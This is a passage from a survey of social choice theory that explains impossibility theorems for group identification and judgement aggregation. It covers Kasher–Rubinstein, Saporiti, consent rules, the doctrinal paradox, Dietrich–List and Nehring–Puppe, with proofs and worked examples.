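| {2} | 0 1 0 | *b*, *a*, *c* |
| {2,3} | 0 1 1 | *b*, *c*, *a* |
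| {1,3} | 1 0 1 | *c*, *a*, *b* |
| {3} | 0 0 1 | *c*, *b*, *a* |

"Is 1 a J?" takes the place of "is *a* over *b*?", and so on. Independence and unanimity mean the same in both problems, so any rule for one is a rule for the other. With more members, this equivalence fails. For instance, a society of four has 14 feasible lists, but no number of alternatives has exactly 14 strict rankings. Saporiti (2011), in *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem*, accordingly calls the two problems related but not the same.

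Saporiti also states the requirement of at least three members, which Kasher and Rubinstein leave out. In a society of two, the only feasible lists are {1} and {2}. The society can choose {1} unless both members submit {2}, and this rule is independent and unanimous but has no dictator.

Neither condition can be dropped. A rule that always returns the same list is independent but not unanimous. Choosing the people with the most supporters, with a fixed list to fall back on if everyone ties, respects unanimity but not independence. In Saporiti's example, five countries decide which of them are democracies. They submit {1}, {1,2}, {3}, {4} and {1,5}, so country 1 wins with three votes. If countries 1, 4 and 5 add country 3 to their lists, country 3 wins with four votes and country 1 loses its place, although nobody has changed their view of country 1.

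### Saporiti's proof

Saporiti proves the theorem with winning coalitions and writes out the case of three members. The opening steps resemble the proof of Arrow's theorem. They show that the same coalitions win for every candidate for membership, and that exactly one of any coalition and its complement wins. With more than three members, the same argument applies to three of them if everyone accepts, or everyone rejects, all the others.

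The central step is to show that if two coalitions *S* and *T* win, so does the coalition of people who belong to both. One profile is enough for this, with everyone accepting any further members.

| | Is 1 a J? | Is 2 a J? | Is 3 a J? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both *S* and *T* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In *S* only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In *T* only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| In neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row is a feasible list. Since *S* and *T* win, the society accepts 1 and 2, so it must reject 3 to avoid the full list. The people who accept 3 therefore form a losing coalition, and their complement, the overlap of *S* and *T*, wins.

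It follows that a winning coalition with more than one member contains a smaller winning coalition. Suppose one member, *h*, is removed. If the rest win, they are the smaller coalition. If they lose, their complement wins, and it overlaps with the original coalition only in *h*, so *h* wins alone. In a finite society, repeating this leads to a single person, *d*, who wins alone. Every coalition that contains *d* also wins, because otherwise its complement would win, and so would the empty overlap between that complement and *d*, contrary to unanimity. Therefore *d* is a dictator.

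### Infinite societies

In *Asking infinite voters 'Who is a J?'*, Fioravanti and Tohmé consider societies with one member for every natural number. Such a society can represent opinions held at different times by counting a German citizen in 1985 and the same citizen in 2018 as two members.

They state that symmetry, weak independence and the liberal principle still allow only self-identification. However, another rule also meets these conditions. It follows everyone's self-description unless infinitely many people call themselves Js and infinitely many do not, in which case it reverses every self-description. This rule violates unanimity, so unanimity has to be restored as a fourth condition. With it, the rest of Sung and Dimitrov's proof works for a society of any size.

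The dictatorship theorem still holds with infinitely many people, because the number of issues is then infinite too. Fioravanti and Tohmé leave the question open, but expect the theorem to fail as Arrow's does with infinitely many voters. The table above extends to an infinite sequence of winning coalitions, with one column for each coalition and one more in which the people outside at least one of them answer yes. The overlap of all the coalitions therefore wins too. If nobody won alone, the coalition of everyone but member 1 would win, as would that of everyone but member 2, and so on. The overlap of these coalitions is empty and by unanimity cannot win, so somebody must win alone.

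### Consent rules

The dictatorship theorem depends on excluding the empty and full lists. If both are feasible, the society can decide each person's membership separately, by any method, and the result is always a feasible list. Samet and Schmeidler (1998), in *Between Liberalism and Democracy*, look for rules in this setting that lie between self-identification and majority voting. Their motivating example is the right to stand for political office, which usually requires support from a small number of other people, but not a majority.

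The 1998 working paper uses a single threshold. The version published in 2003 uses two, as Cho and Saporiti (2015) explain in *Incentives, Fairness, and Efficiency in Group Identification*, and its rules are known as consent rules. Each rule is defined by two positive whole numbers, *s* and *t*. People who call themselves Js are classified as Js if at least *s* members of the society, including themselves, agree. For people who call themselves non-Js, the threshold is *t*, again including themselves. If too few members agree, the person receives the opposite classification.

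Take a club of five with *s* = 2 and *t* = 3:

| | Own view | Members who share it, including the person | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | J | 2 | 2 | J |
| Bob | J | 1 | 2 | not a J |
| Carla | not a J | 2 | 3 | J |
| Dan | not a J | 3 | 3 | not a J |

In this club of five, anyone with three or more votes in favour, counting their own, is a J, and anyone with one or none is not. With exactly two votes, the person's own view decides. Bob is not a J because only he considers himself one, and he would need one other supporter. Carla is a J against her will because three of the five consider her one.

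The thresholds may add up to at most *n* + 2. If the sum were larger, some people whom the society accepted as Js, but who did not consider themselves Js, would lose their membership by changing their minds, which would violate monotonicity. Self-identification is the consent rule with *s* = *t* = 1. For an odd number of members, majority voting has *s* = *t* = (*n* + 1)/2, so both thresholds are 3 in a club of five. With *s* = *n* and *t* = 1, only those whom everyone accepts are Js.

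The smaller the sum of the thresholds, the more a person's own view counts. It is decisive when the sum is 2, has the same weight as anyone else's when the sum is *n* + 1, and has no weight at all when the sum is *n* + 2.

Samet and Schmeidler proved that the consent rules are exactly the rules that satisfy monotonicity, strict independence and a stronger form of symmetry. This symmetry requires that exchanging members' names, both as voters and as candidates for membership, changes only the names in the result. If Adam takes Barry's name, the question whether Adam may read a certain book becomes the question whether Barry may. The exchange preserves the link between people and their own membership, so a rule may use this link. Anonymity would break the link because it exchanges only the voters' lists. In the working paper, a further condition makes the two thresholds equal by requiring the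 society to reach the same division whether it asks who is a J or who is not.

Unlike these conditions, the liberal principle gives people an explicit right over their own membership, and self-identification is the only consent rule that satisfies it. If *s* is at least 2 and everyone names only themselves, the list is empty although everyone claims to be a J. If *t* is at least 2 and everyone names all the others but not themselves, the list includes everyone although everyone denies being a J.

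Samet and Schmeidler also derive self-identification, where each person decides their own membership, from the idea that a group should define itself. This idea seems circular, since one must know who the Hobbits are before one can ask them who is a Hobbit. They avoid the circle by requiring that a rule's list of Hobbits stay the same if non-Hobbits change their views about the people on it. Self-identification is the only rule that satisfies this requirement together with monotonicity, independence and the condition that makes the thresholds equal.

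Cho and Saporiti give a reason to want independence and monotonicity. Suppose members may submit any list, and each wants the society's decision about each person to match their own opinion of that person. Then the independent and monotone rules are exactly the rules under which nobody can gain by submitting a false list.

### Self-identification without independence

Miller (2009), in *Essays on Law and Economics*, derives self-identification without assuming independence. Miller starts from the United States government's 1997 decision to let people state their own race in federal statistics and be counted in more than one racial group. The 2000 census was the first to apply this decision.

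With several groups, there are two ways to compile a list of people who are both Asian and White. One can ask directly who is both, or compile separate lists of Asians and Whites and take the names on both. Miller requires the two methods to give the same result, and requires the same for "Asian or White", where the second method combines the two lists. A third condition is that each person's membership of each group depends on people's opinions.

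Majority voting fails the first requirement. Suppose one of three people considers Ann both Asian and White, another considers her only Asian, and the third considers her only White. Majorities put her on the list of Asians and on the list of Whites, but only one of the three would put her on a list of people who are both.

The requirement for "and" implies that each person's membership depends on a fixed set of opinions, all of which must be favourable. The requirement for "or" implies that one favourable opinion from a fixed set is both necessary and enough. Both requirements can hold only if the set contains a single opinion, much as the city planner who wanted both kinds of separability had to rely on one attribute. These requirements allow it to be anybody's opinion of anybody, but if there are at least three people and exchanging their names must not affect the result, it has to be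 the person's opinion of themselves.

Miller recommends self-identification for collecting data but not for allocating legal rights, because people who would benefit from membership have a reason to claim it falsely. Cho and Saporiti's result does not rule out such false claims, since it assumes that people want the list to match their sincere opinions. The objection applies to the Law of Return, where membership brings citizenship. Miller concludes that a sensible rule for allocating rights must violate the separability requirements, and that whoever sets the agenda may then be able to change who receives a right by splitting one question into two.

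## The doctrinal paradox and the first theorems on judgements, 1986 to 2007

Courts often split one question into several, and the verdict can depend on whether the judges vote on the original question or on the separate ones. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this in 1986. In an example they gave in 1993, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (*p*) and the defendant broke it (*q*).

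| | *p*: valid contract | *q*: breach | *p* and *q*: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The defendant wins by two to one if the judges vote on liability, but loses if they vote on the contract and the breach and let the verdict follow. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Each judge is consistent, but a court that votes on all three questions arrives at (1,1,0), which is infeasible. This happens because different majorities support *p* and *q*, and only Judge 1 belongs to both.

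With more than two premises, the majorities that accept them may have no member in common. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three employees who own their company and consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if and only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though each claim has the support of two employees.

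The questions can also come up at different times. A party may promise, by majority vote, lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, then find in September that most members oppose the cuts to other spending that the two promises together require. Because the problem can affect any group that reasons about connected questions, List and Pettit call it a discursive dilemma.

### List and Pettit's theorem

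List and Pettit asked whether other rules could avoid the problem. They proved that no aggregator satisfies both anonymity and systematicity if the propositions include *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*". The theorem applies to aggregators that accept every profile of feasible evaluations and always produce a complete and consistent result.

The court's table is enough to prove this for three judges. Let "not both" stand for the negation of "*p* and *q*". Two judges accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept "not both". Anonymity means that it doesn't matter which two judges support a proposition, and systematicity means that it doesn't matter which proposition they support, so the court must accept all three propositions or reject all three. It cannot accept them all, because *p* and *q* together contradict "not both". It cannot reject them all either, because rejecting "not both" means accepting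 "*p* and *q*", which contradicts rejecting *p* and rejecting *q*.

For a larger odd number of judges, one can add pairs in which one judge holds (1,1,1) and the other (0,0,0). Each pair adds one supporter for each of the three propositions, so the argument still works. If the number of judges is even and half accept "*p* and *q*" while half reject it, the two conditions require the same answer to that proposition and its negation. This is just the problem of ties, which arises even with a single issue, so the odd case is the substantive part of the theorem.

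Neither unanimity nor monotonicity appears in the proof. The theorem thus excludes even rules that would go against the judges' unanimous view.

### The relation to Arrow's theorem

In a companion paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), List and Pettit compare this theorem with Arrow's and find that neither is a straightforward corollary of the other. Arrow's theorem is about rankings, and the court's four feasible evaluations are not the rankings of any set of alternatives. Arrow assumes less about the rule in two respects. He excludes only dictators, whereas List and Pettit require anonymity, and he requires independence instead of systematicity. Because their theorem assumes anonymity, it does not rule out giving a presiding judge two votes. However, Arrow also assumes unanimity, which List and Pettit do not need.

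One could try to turn judgements into preferences by treating each whole evaluation as an alternative. But a judge who submits an evaluation reveals only which one they put first, and the rest of their ranking matters. Suppose that the three judges rank the possible answers on contract and breach as follows:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 1 | 0 1 | 1 0 | 0 0 |
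| Judge 2 | 1 0 | 0 1 | 1 1 | 0 0 |
| Judge 3 | 0 1 | 1 1 | 1 0 | 0 0 |

Their first choices are the ones that produced the doctrinal paradox. But there is no cycle at the top, because a majority prefers 0 1 (no contract, but conduct that would have broken one) to each of the other three. List and Pettit also give rankings that produce a cycle without a doctrinal paradox.

Rankings can be translated into judgements, as the cyclic coding shows, and the proof carries over as well. In Condorcet's profile, each of the three questions receives two yes answers, so an anonymous and systematic rule must return yes on all three or no on all three, and either result is a cycle.

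List and Pettit trace both paradoxes to the information that such rules ignore, an idea they take from Donald Saari's work on preferences. Under independence and anonymity, the result depends only on the number of yes answers in each column. The court's totals are 2, 2 and 1. Three judges who all contradict themselves, two holding (1,1,0) and one holding (0,0,1), would produce the same totals, so the rule must give both panels the same result. Saari argues that a rule that cannot distinguish rational from irrational voters is bound to fail to give rational results, and he attributes this failure to independence.

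Applied to judgements, this argument leads to a false conclusion. The court could accept a proposition only when all three judges do, just as the oligarchy in the earlier example required both Ann and Bob to agree. That rule also depends only on the totals, but its result is always consistent if the judges are consistent.

### The dispute over systematicity

List and Pettit's theorem does not apply to the rule that requires all three judges to agree, because that rule is not systematic. The theorem's relevance to courts therefore depends largely on whether a court has any reason to treat propositions such as *p* and "not both" alike.

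List and Pettit defend systematicity as even-handedness between propositions, though they admit that it is demanding. One objection is that premises and conclusions play different roles. The judges' views on liability follow from their views on the contract and the breach, so it seems natural for the court to settle those two questions first and derive the verdict from them (premise-based voting). List and Pettit consider this approach promising, but note that people may disagree about which propositions are the premises. For example, someone who is sure that the contract was valid and that the defendant is not liable may conclude from this that there was no breach.

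They also asked whether the impossibility would hold under a weaker condition that requires equal treatment only for propositions of the same logical form. It does not hold for the court's three propositions. The rule that requires all judges to agree meets the weaker condition because it treats *p* and *q* alike, and no other proposition in the example shares the form of "*p* and *q*" or of its negation. The impossibility in this example therefore depends on treating simple and compound propositions, or propositions and their negations, in the same way.

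### Independence and richer agendas

Later authors replaced systematicity with independence, a weaker condition, and so needed more propositions in the agenda. The agenda is the set of propositions under consideration, together with their negations.

In *Logical Constraints on Judgement Aggregation*, Pauly and van Hees (2006) proved a theorem of this kind for agendas that contain at least two simple claims, every simple claim that occurs in a compound one, and the conjunction of any two simple claims or their negations. On such an agenda, every independent aggregator is either a dictatorship or a constant function, which gives the same result for every profile.

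With two claims, *p* and *q*, the agenda includes "*p* and *q*", "*p* but not *q*", "*q* but not *p*" and "neither". On this agenda, the rule that requires everyone's agreement can produce inconsistent judgements. If one judge accepts only *p* and another only *q*, the court must reject both claims, which commits it to "neither". But both judges reject "neither", so the court must reject that too.

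Exactly one of the four conjunctions is true, so each judge accepts exactly one, and the court must too. This is the hiring committee's problem with four candidates instead of three, and the same argument shows that one judge is a dictator. The judge who decides which conjunction the court accepts also decides *p* and *q*.

Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation*, gives a reason for wanting independence, namely that whoever writes the agenda may be able to choose the result. Suppose a cabinet of three equal camps considers the claims *a*, "we can afford a budget deficit", and *b*, "spending on education should be raised". The first camp accepts both claims, the second accepts only *a*, and the third accepts neither, so a majority accepts *a* and rejects *b*. If the prime minister replaces *b* with "*a* if and only if *b*", the first and third camps accept the new claim, and the first and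 second still accept *a*. Together, these two majority decisions imply *b*.

Ordinary independence does not prevent this, since majority voting satisfies it on both agendas. It only ensures that adding or removing other propositions does not change the decision on a given proposition. To stop rewording from changing the outcome as well, Dietrich requires independence for complete descriptions, such as "*a* but not *b*". Whether the group adopts a description then depends only on who submits it. He proved that on any agenda with at least two propositions that are not trivially related, only dictatorships and constant rules meet this requirement. The result applies even to an agenda of just *a* and *b*, which have no logical connection.

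He does not assume unanimity, because it follows from his other assumptions. There are at least three feasible evaluations. Suppose the result is *B*, and one person switches from *A* to *B*. If the result changed, it could only change to *A*, because every evaluation other than *A* and *B* has the same supporters as before. Suppose it did, and that this person instead submits a third evaluation, *C*. Compared with submitting *A*, the supporters of *B* are the same, so the result must be *B*. Compared with submitting *B*, the supporters of *A* are the same, so the result must be *A*. It cannot be both, so the result stays *B* when the person switches from *A* to *B*.

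Now suppose that the result is not *A* when everyone submits *A*. Take any profile, call its result *B*, and let people switch to *B* one at a time. The result stays *B* throughout. If everyone then switches from *B* to *A*, only *A* and *B* gain or lose supporters, so the result must be one of these two. It is not *A* by assumption, so it is *B*. Every profile therefore has the same result as the profile in which everyone submits *A*, so the rule is constant.

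Dietrich nevertheless considers independence problematic, because it prevents a group from accepting a conclusion on the ground that it accepts the premises. Giving up systematicity but keeping independence does not answer this objection. Mongin (2008) later derived dictatorship from a weaker form of independence, but needed a slightly larger agenda.

### Dietrich and List's theorems

These results rely on particular lists of propositions. *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005; journal version 2007) instead describes how the propositions must be connected.

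They call an agenda minimally connected if it meets two requirements:

- Some minimal infeasible combination contains at least three positions.
- Some minimal infeasible combination becomes feasible if one reverses an even number of its positions.

The court's agenda meets both requirements. The positions *p*, *q* and "not both" form a minimal infeasible combination, and reversing *p* and *q* makes it feasible. The judges' earlier agenda of *p*, *q* and "*p* if and only if *q*" meets only the size requirement. Its infeasible patterns are those with an even number of yes answers, and reversing two answers leaves that number even. Dietrich and List report that Ron Holzman pointed out to them that the reversal requirement fails exactly when the feasible set is affine.

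On a minimally connected agenda, every systematic aggregator is a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship, in which the group always takes the opposite of one person's position. The court cannot have an inverse dictator, because the opposite of (1,0,0) is (0,1,1), which is infeasible. List and Pettit's theorem follows from this one, because neither kind of rule is anonymous when there are two or more people. This theorem also rules out giving a presiding judge two votes.

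Both requirements are needed if there are at least three people. If every minimal infeasible combination has at most two positions, majority voting by an odd number of people is always consistent, because majorities for two incompatible positions would share a member, who would have to hold both. If reversing an even number of positions in a minimal infeasible combination never makes it feasible, parity rules are always consistent.

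To replace systematicity with independence and unanimity, Dietrich and List need a further condition. One position conditionally entails another if it entails it together with other positions from the agenda. These other positions must be compatible with the first position and, separately, with the negation of the second, so that they alone neither rule out the first nor entail the second. For example, *p* conditionally entails "*p* and *q*", given *q*. An agenda is path-connected if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every position to every other, leaving aside propositions that are always true or always false. For finite agendas, this is the same as being totally blocked.

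The court's agenda is not path-connected, because none of the ten conditional entailments that Dokow and Holzman list for it leads from rejecting one proposition to accepting another. Rejecting *p*, for instance, commits a judge to rejecting "*p* and *q*", but no chain of entailments that starts with rejecting *p* leads to accepting any proposition.

If an agenda is both minimally connected and path-connected, every independent and unanimous aggregator is a dictatorship. The first step of the proof is to show that the aggregator is systematic. Suppose *S* is a winning coalition for *p*, and *p* entails *q* given some other positions. Suppose also that everyone holds those other positions, the members of *S* accept both *p* and *q*, and everyone else rejects both. By unanimity the group adopts the other positions, and it accepts *p* because *S* wins. It must therefore accept *q*, so *S* also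 wins on *q*. Since chains of such entailments link every pair of positions, the same coalitions win on every position.

The requirement about reversal then shows that a winning coalition still wins when it gains members. Suppose that *S* wins but a larger coalition *T* that contains it loses, so that the people outside *T* win. Take a minimal infeasible combination that becomes feasible if one reverses two of its positions, *p* and *q*. (For a larger even number, the proof needs an extra step.)

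| | *p* | *q* | Other positions in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of *S* | reject | accept | accept |
| In *T* but not in *S* | reject | reject | accept |
| Outside *T* | accept | reject | accept |

Each row is feasible. Exactly the people outside *T* accept *p*, exactly the members of *S* accept *q*, and everyone accepts the rest. The group must therefore accept the whole combination, which is infeasible, so *T* wins. This step fails for a parity rule, because one more yes vote can change the group's verdict from yes to no.

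Because of the requirement about size, the overlap of two winning coalitions, *S* and *T*, also wins. Let *p*, *q* and *r* belong to a minimal infeasible combination. Suppose people in both coalitions reject only *p*, people in *T* but not in *S* reject only *r*, and everyone outside *T* rejects only *q*. The supporters of *q* are exactly the members of *T*, and those of *r* include all of *S*, so the group accepts both. It also accepts the rest of the combination by unanimity, so it must reject *p*. Only the people in both coalitions reject *p*, so the overlap wins. A finite society therefore has a dictator, as in Saporiti's proof.

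Arrow's theorem for strict rankings follows once one checks the two conditions. The positions "*a* over *b*", "*b* over *c*" and "*c* over *a*" form a minimal infeasible combination of three. Reversing the first two gives the ranking *c*, *b*, *a*, so the agenda is minimally connected. For path-connectedness, the hardest case is a chain from a comparison to its own reverse:

| From | Given | To |
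|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | *b* over *c* | *a* over *c* |
| *a* over *c* | *b* over *a* | *b* over *c* |
| *b* over *c* | *c* over *a* | *b* over *a* |

Similar chains link all other comparisons. For rankings that allow ties, Dietrich and List obtain a slightly weaker version of Arrow's theorem, because their independence and unanimity conditions are then stronger than his.

Partitions and partial orders give agendas that are minimally connected but not path-connected. For these agendas, systematicity therefore leads to a dictator or an inverse dictator, but independence and unanimity together do not. This fits the oligarchies that Fishburn and Rubinstein found in 1986.

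### Judgements about what is necessary or possible

Dietrich and List's theorems also hold in modal logic, which adds "necessarily" and "possibly" to ordinary propositions. If the agenda may include plain factual claims, the examples above carry over unchanged. In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) therefore ask what happens if every proposition must contain a modal operator. They build the whole agenda from a single factual claim.

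In modal logic, "necessarily *p*" is true in a situation if *p* is true in every situation accessible from it, and "possibly *p*" is true if *p* is true in at least one. In one of Nagai and Ono's models, most situations form a ring, and each gives access only to the situation a fixed number of steps ahead. A separate starting point gives access to several neighbouring situations on the ring.

For a small example, let the ring be the four seasons, and let *p* be the claim that a mountain pass is open. The starting point is a traveller who knows that it is winter or spring, but not which. "Necessarily *p*" means that the pass is open in both winter and spring. "Necessarily necessarily *p*" moves the claim one season ahead, to spring and summer, and so on. Suppose that one member of a committee thinks the pass closes only in autumn, another thinks it closes only in winter, and a third thinks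 it never closes:

| | Open in winter and spring | Open in spring and summer | Open in summer and autumn | Open in autumn and winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The majority's first three answers imply that the pass is open all year, which contradicts the fourth. The propositions are connected because the seasons they cover overlap. For example, given that the pass is open in autumn and winter, the proposition that it is open in spring and summer entails that it is open in winter and spring. Chains of such entailments lead from every proposition to every other.

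Nagai and Ono prove that dictatorship is unavoidable on many rings of this kind, under unanimity and a condition they call positive-negative neutrality, which says that a coalition can carry a proposition exactly when it can carry its negation. If the ring has *r* situations and each step covers *k* of them, *r* and *k* must have no common factor greater than 1, and *k* must be less than *r*/3. The accessible situations must all lie within some stretch of *k* + 1 neighbours on the ring and include both ends of it. The seasons satisfy these conditions with *r* = 4 and *k* = 1.

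A second model shows that "possibly" need not loosen the connections. This model has no separate starting point, and each season gives access to itself and the next. "Necessarily possibly necessarily *p*" is true in winter exactly when "necessarily *p*" is true in spring. Nagai and Ono prove this equivalence for every ring whose accessible situations are arranged symmetrically. Repeatedly adding "necessarily possibly" therefore moves the claim around the ring, as repeating "necessarily" did in the other model, and the same impossibility follows.

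Earlier theorems took the connections between propositions as given, whereas here they come from the pattern of accessible situations. But the theorem is closer to the results that assume systematicity than to Arrow's, because it depends on positive-negative neutrality, which is stronger than independence. Without neutrality, the committee could declare the pass open in two seasons only when every member agrees. Its answers would always be consistent, since they would describe a pass that is open in exactly the seasons when every member thinks it is. This rule satisfies independence and unanimity and has no dictator.

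## Which feasible sets force a dictator under monotone rules: Nehring and Puppe, 2002 to 2010

Rules that require everybody's agreement have appeared as exceptions for partitions, the court and the mountain pass. Whether a feasible set allows such exceptions depends on how its positions entail one another. The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe found the exact condition for rules that are monotone as well as independent and unanimous. They came to it from voting theory, in a 2002 manuscript that remained unpublished, and presented its results in several papers up to 2010.

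### Rules that reward honesty

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns elections with three or more alternatives, each of which can win. If voters may have any preferences at all, a dictatorship is the only rule under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting them. The known way to avoid this result was to restrict voters' preferences. Preferences over tax rates, for example, are single-peaked if each voter has an ideal rate and likes other rates less the further they lie from it in either direction. With such preferences, if an odd number of voters each name a rate and the median rate wins, no voter can gain by lying. A voter whose ideal lies below the median can change the result only by naming a rate above it, which pushes the result up, away from the ideal.

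In *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part I*, Nehring and Puppe extend this idea to alternatives that do not lie on a line. They define an evaluation *y* as lying between *x* and *z* if *y* agrees with both wherever *x* and *z* agree. A person's preferences are single-peaked in the general sense if they prefer *y* to *z* whenever *y* lies between their ideal evaluation and *z*. This means they prefer *y* if it matches their ideal on every issue where *z* does, and on at least one more.

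Nehring and Puppe prove that, with such preferences, a rule allows every feasible evaluation to win and nobody to gain by lying exactly when it applies an independent and monotone aggregator to the voters' ideals. To see why nobody can gain by lying under such a rule, suppose Ann lies and the result matches her ideal on some issue. Had she been honest, that position would have had at least as much support, so by monotonicity the honest result matches her ideal there too. The honest result therefore lies between her ideal and the result of the lie, so she gains nothing by lying. Cho and Saporiti's theorem about lists of Js is the case in which every evaluation is feasible.

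Unanimity follows from monotonicity if every feasible evaluation can win, so it needs no separate assumption here. The search for strategy-proof voting rules without a dictator therefore became a search for feasible sets that allow a monotone, independent, unanimous and non-dictatorial aggregator.

### The entailment graph

An evaluation is infeasible exactly when it contains a minimal infeasible combination, so these combinations determine the feasible set. They also determine the conditional entailments that Dietrich and List used. A position *u* conditionally entails a position *v* on another issue exactly when some minimal infeasible combination contains both *u* and the opposite of *v*. The other positions in the combination are the conditions.

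These entailments form a directed graph with two points for each issue, one for yes and one for no, and an arrow from *u* to *v* whenever *u* conditionally entails *v*. If *u* entails *v*, then the opposite of *v* also entails the opposite of *u* under the same conditions. A feasible set is totally blocked if a path of arrows leads from every position to every other, including from yes to no on the same issue.

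The court's three propositions give the following graph, with *r* for "*p* and *q*":

| Minimal infeasible combination | Arrows |
|---|---|
| no to *p*, yes to *r* | no to *p* → no to *r*; yes to *r* → yes to *p* |
| no to *q*, yes to *r* | no to *q* → no to *r*; yes to *r* → yes to *q* |
| yes to *p*, yes to *q*, no to *r* | yes to *p* → yes to *r*; yes to *q* → yes to *r*; yes to *p* → no to *q*; yes to *q* → no to *p*; no to *r* → no to *p*; no to *r* → no to *q* |

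One can reach every other position from any yes but only the other noes from a no, so the set is not totally blocked.

Rankings of three or more alternatives, by contrast, are totally blocked, because Dietrich and List's chains lead from every comparison to every other, including its own reverse.

Nehring and Puppe (2010), in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, prove that every monotone, independent and unanimous aggregator is a dictatorship if and only if the feasible set is totally blocked. Without monotonicity, total blockedness is still necessary but no longer sufficient, because some totally blocked sets are affine and admit parity rules.

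For monotone rules, the theorem covers several earlier results. Suppose a committee of at least *k* and at most *k*′ members must be chosen from three or more candidates, where *k* is at least 1 and *k*′ is less than the number of candidates. Accepting one candidate conditionally entails rejecting another, because the committee may be full, and rejecting one conditionally entails accepting another, because the committee may be short of members, so the feasible set is totally blocked. Two examples are filling a single post and Kasher and Rubinstein's requirement of at least one J and at least one non-J.

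When there is only one post to fill, no feasible evaluation lies between two others, so any preferences over the candidates count as single-peaked. Nehring and Puppe (2005) use this to derive the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part II*.

Proving that a set is totally blocked requires finding only enough arrows, while proving that it is not may require finding all of them. But if some position belongs to no minimal infeasible combination, no arrow leaves it, so the set cannot be totally blocked and no other arrows need checking.

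### Winning coalitions must overlap

The proof depends on a condition that Nehring and Puppe call the intersection property. Under a monotone rule, a coalition that wins on a position still wins if it gains members. The intersection property requires that whenever one chooses a winning coalition for each position in a minimal infeasible combination, at least one person belongs to all the chosen coalitions.

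The intersection property is necessary and sufficient for the group's evaluation always to be feasible. If the group adopted an infeasible evaluation, it would adopt every position in some minimal infeasible combination. The supporters of each position would form a winning coalition, so by the intersection property somebody would support them all, which is impossible because each person's evaluation is feasible. Conversely, suppose that each position in a minimal infeasible combination has a winning coalition, but nobody belongs to all of these coalitions. Let each person reject one position whose coalition they are not in and accept all the others, which is possible because the combination is minimal. Each position then has the support of at least its whole winning coalition, so by monotonicity the group adopts the entire infeasible combination.

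As in Dietrich and List's proof, a coalition that wins on one position also wins on any position an arrow leads to, so on a totally blocked set the same coalitions win on every position. Such a set must also have a minimal infeasible combination of at least three positions. If every minimal infeasible combination had only two, every arrow would be an unconditional entailment, and a path from a yes to the no on the same issue would make the yes impossible.

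Let *S* be a winning coalition that contains no smaller one, and let *d* be one of its members. Without *d*, the coalition loses, so the people outside *S* together with *d* win. Now choose three positions from a combination of three or more. Assign *S* to the first, the outsiders with *d* to the second, and any winning coalition *V* to the third. The three coalitions must have a member in common, and only *d* belongs to both of the first two, so every winning coalition *V* contains *d*. The people other than *d* therefore lose, so *d* wins alone and is a dictator. Monotonicity ensures that a winning coalition still wins when more people join it, which Dietrich and List needed their requirement about reversing an even number of positions to show.

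If a set is not totally blocked, one can construct a rule without a dictator. On some issues, one position may lead to its opposite but not the other way round, as each yes does for the court. The position that leads to its opposite is called hard here, and the opposite easy. If there are such issues, the rule can require unanimity to adopt a hard position and let one person decide all other issues. If a minimal infeasible combination contains an easy position, all its other positions are hard. If the group adopted such a combination, everyone would hold the hard positions and at least one person would also hold the easy one. That person would then hold the whole infeasible combination, which is impossible. If there are no such issues, either the issues fall into unconnected parts that can have different dictators, or a unanimity rule works.

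### Quota rules

If a monotone and independent rule is anonymous, the group's answer on each issue depends only on how many members answer yes. Each issue has an acceptance threshold *a*. The group answers yes if at least *a* of its *n* members do, and no if at least *n* + 1 − *a* members answer no.

If a position needs *t* supporters, a winning coalition for it can leave out up to *n* − *t* people. Winning coalitions for several positions can lack a common member exactly when each of the *n* people can be left out of at least one of them. The intersection property therefore requires the numbers *n* − *t* to add up to less than *n* across the positions in every minimal infeasible combination.

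For the court, let the thresholds for *p*, *q* and *r* be *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃:

| Minimal infeasible combination | Condition | In simpler form |
|---|---|---|
| no to *p*, yes to *r* | (*a*₁ − 1) + (*n* − *a*₃) < *n* | *a*₁ ≤ *a*₃ |
| no to *q*, yes to *r* | (*a*₂ − 1) + (*n* − *a*₃) < *n* | *a*₂ ≤ *a*₃ |
| yes to *p*, yes to *q*, no to *r* | (*n* − *a*₁) + (*n* − *a*₂) + (*a*₃ − 1) < *n* | *a*₃ ≤ *a*₁ + *a*₂ − *n* |

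Since *a*₁ ≤ *a*₃ ≤ *a*₁ + *a*₂ − *n*, the threshold *a*₂ is at least *n*. By the same argument, so is *a*₁, and *a*₃ is at least as large as *a*₁. No threshold can exceed *n*, so all three equal *n*, and the only anonymous and monotone rule accepts a proposition exactly when every judge accepts it.

Even a near-unanimous threshold does not guarantee consistency. Suppose nine judges require eight votes for each premise. If eight accept *p*, eight accept *q* and seven accept both, the court accepts both premises and so must accept *r*, which has seven votes. Now suppose the same seven judges accept all three propositions and the other two reject all three. The court must again accept *r* by independence, because the same judges accept it, but it rejects *p*, which has only seven votes.

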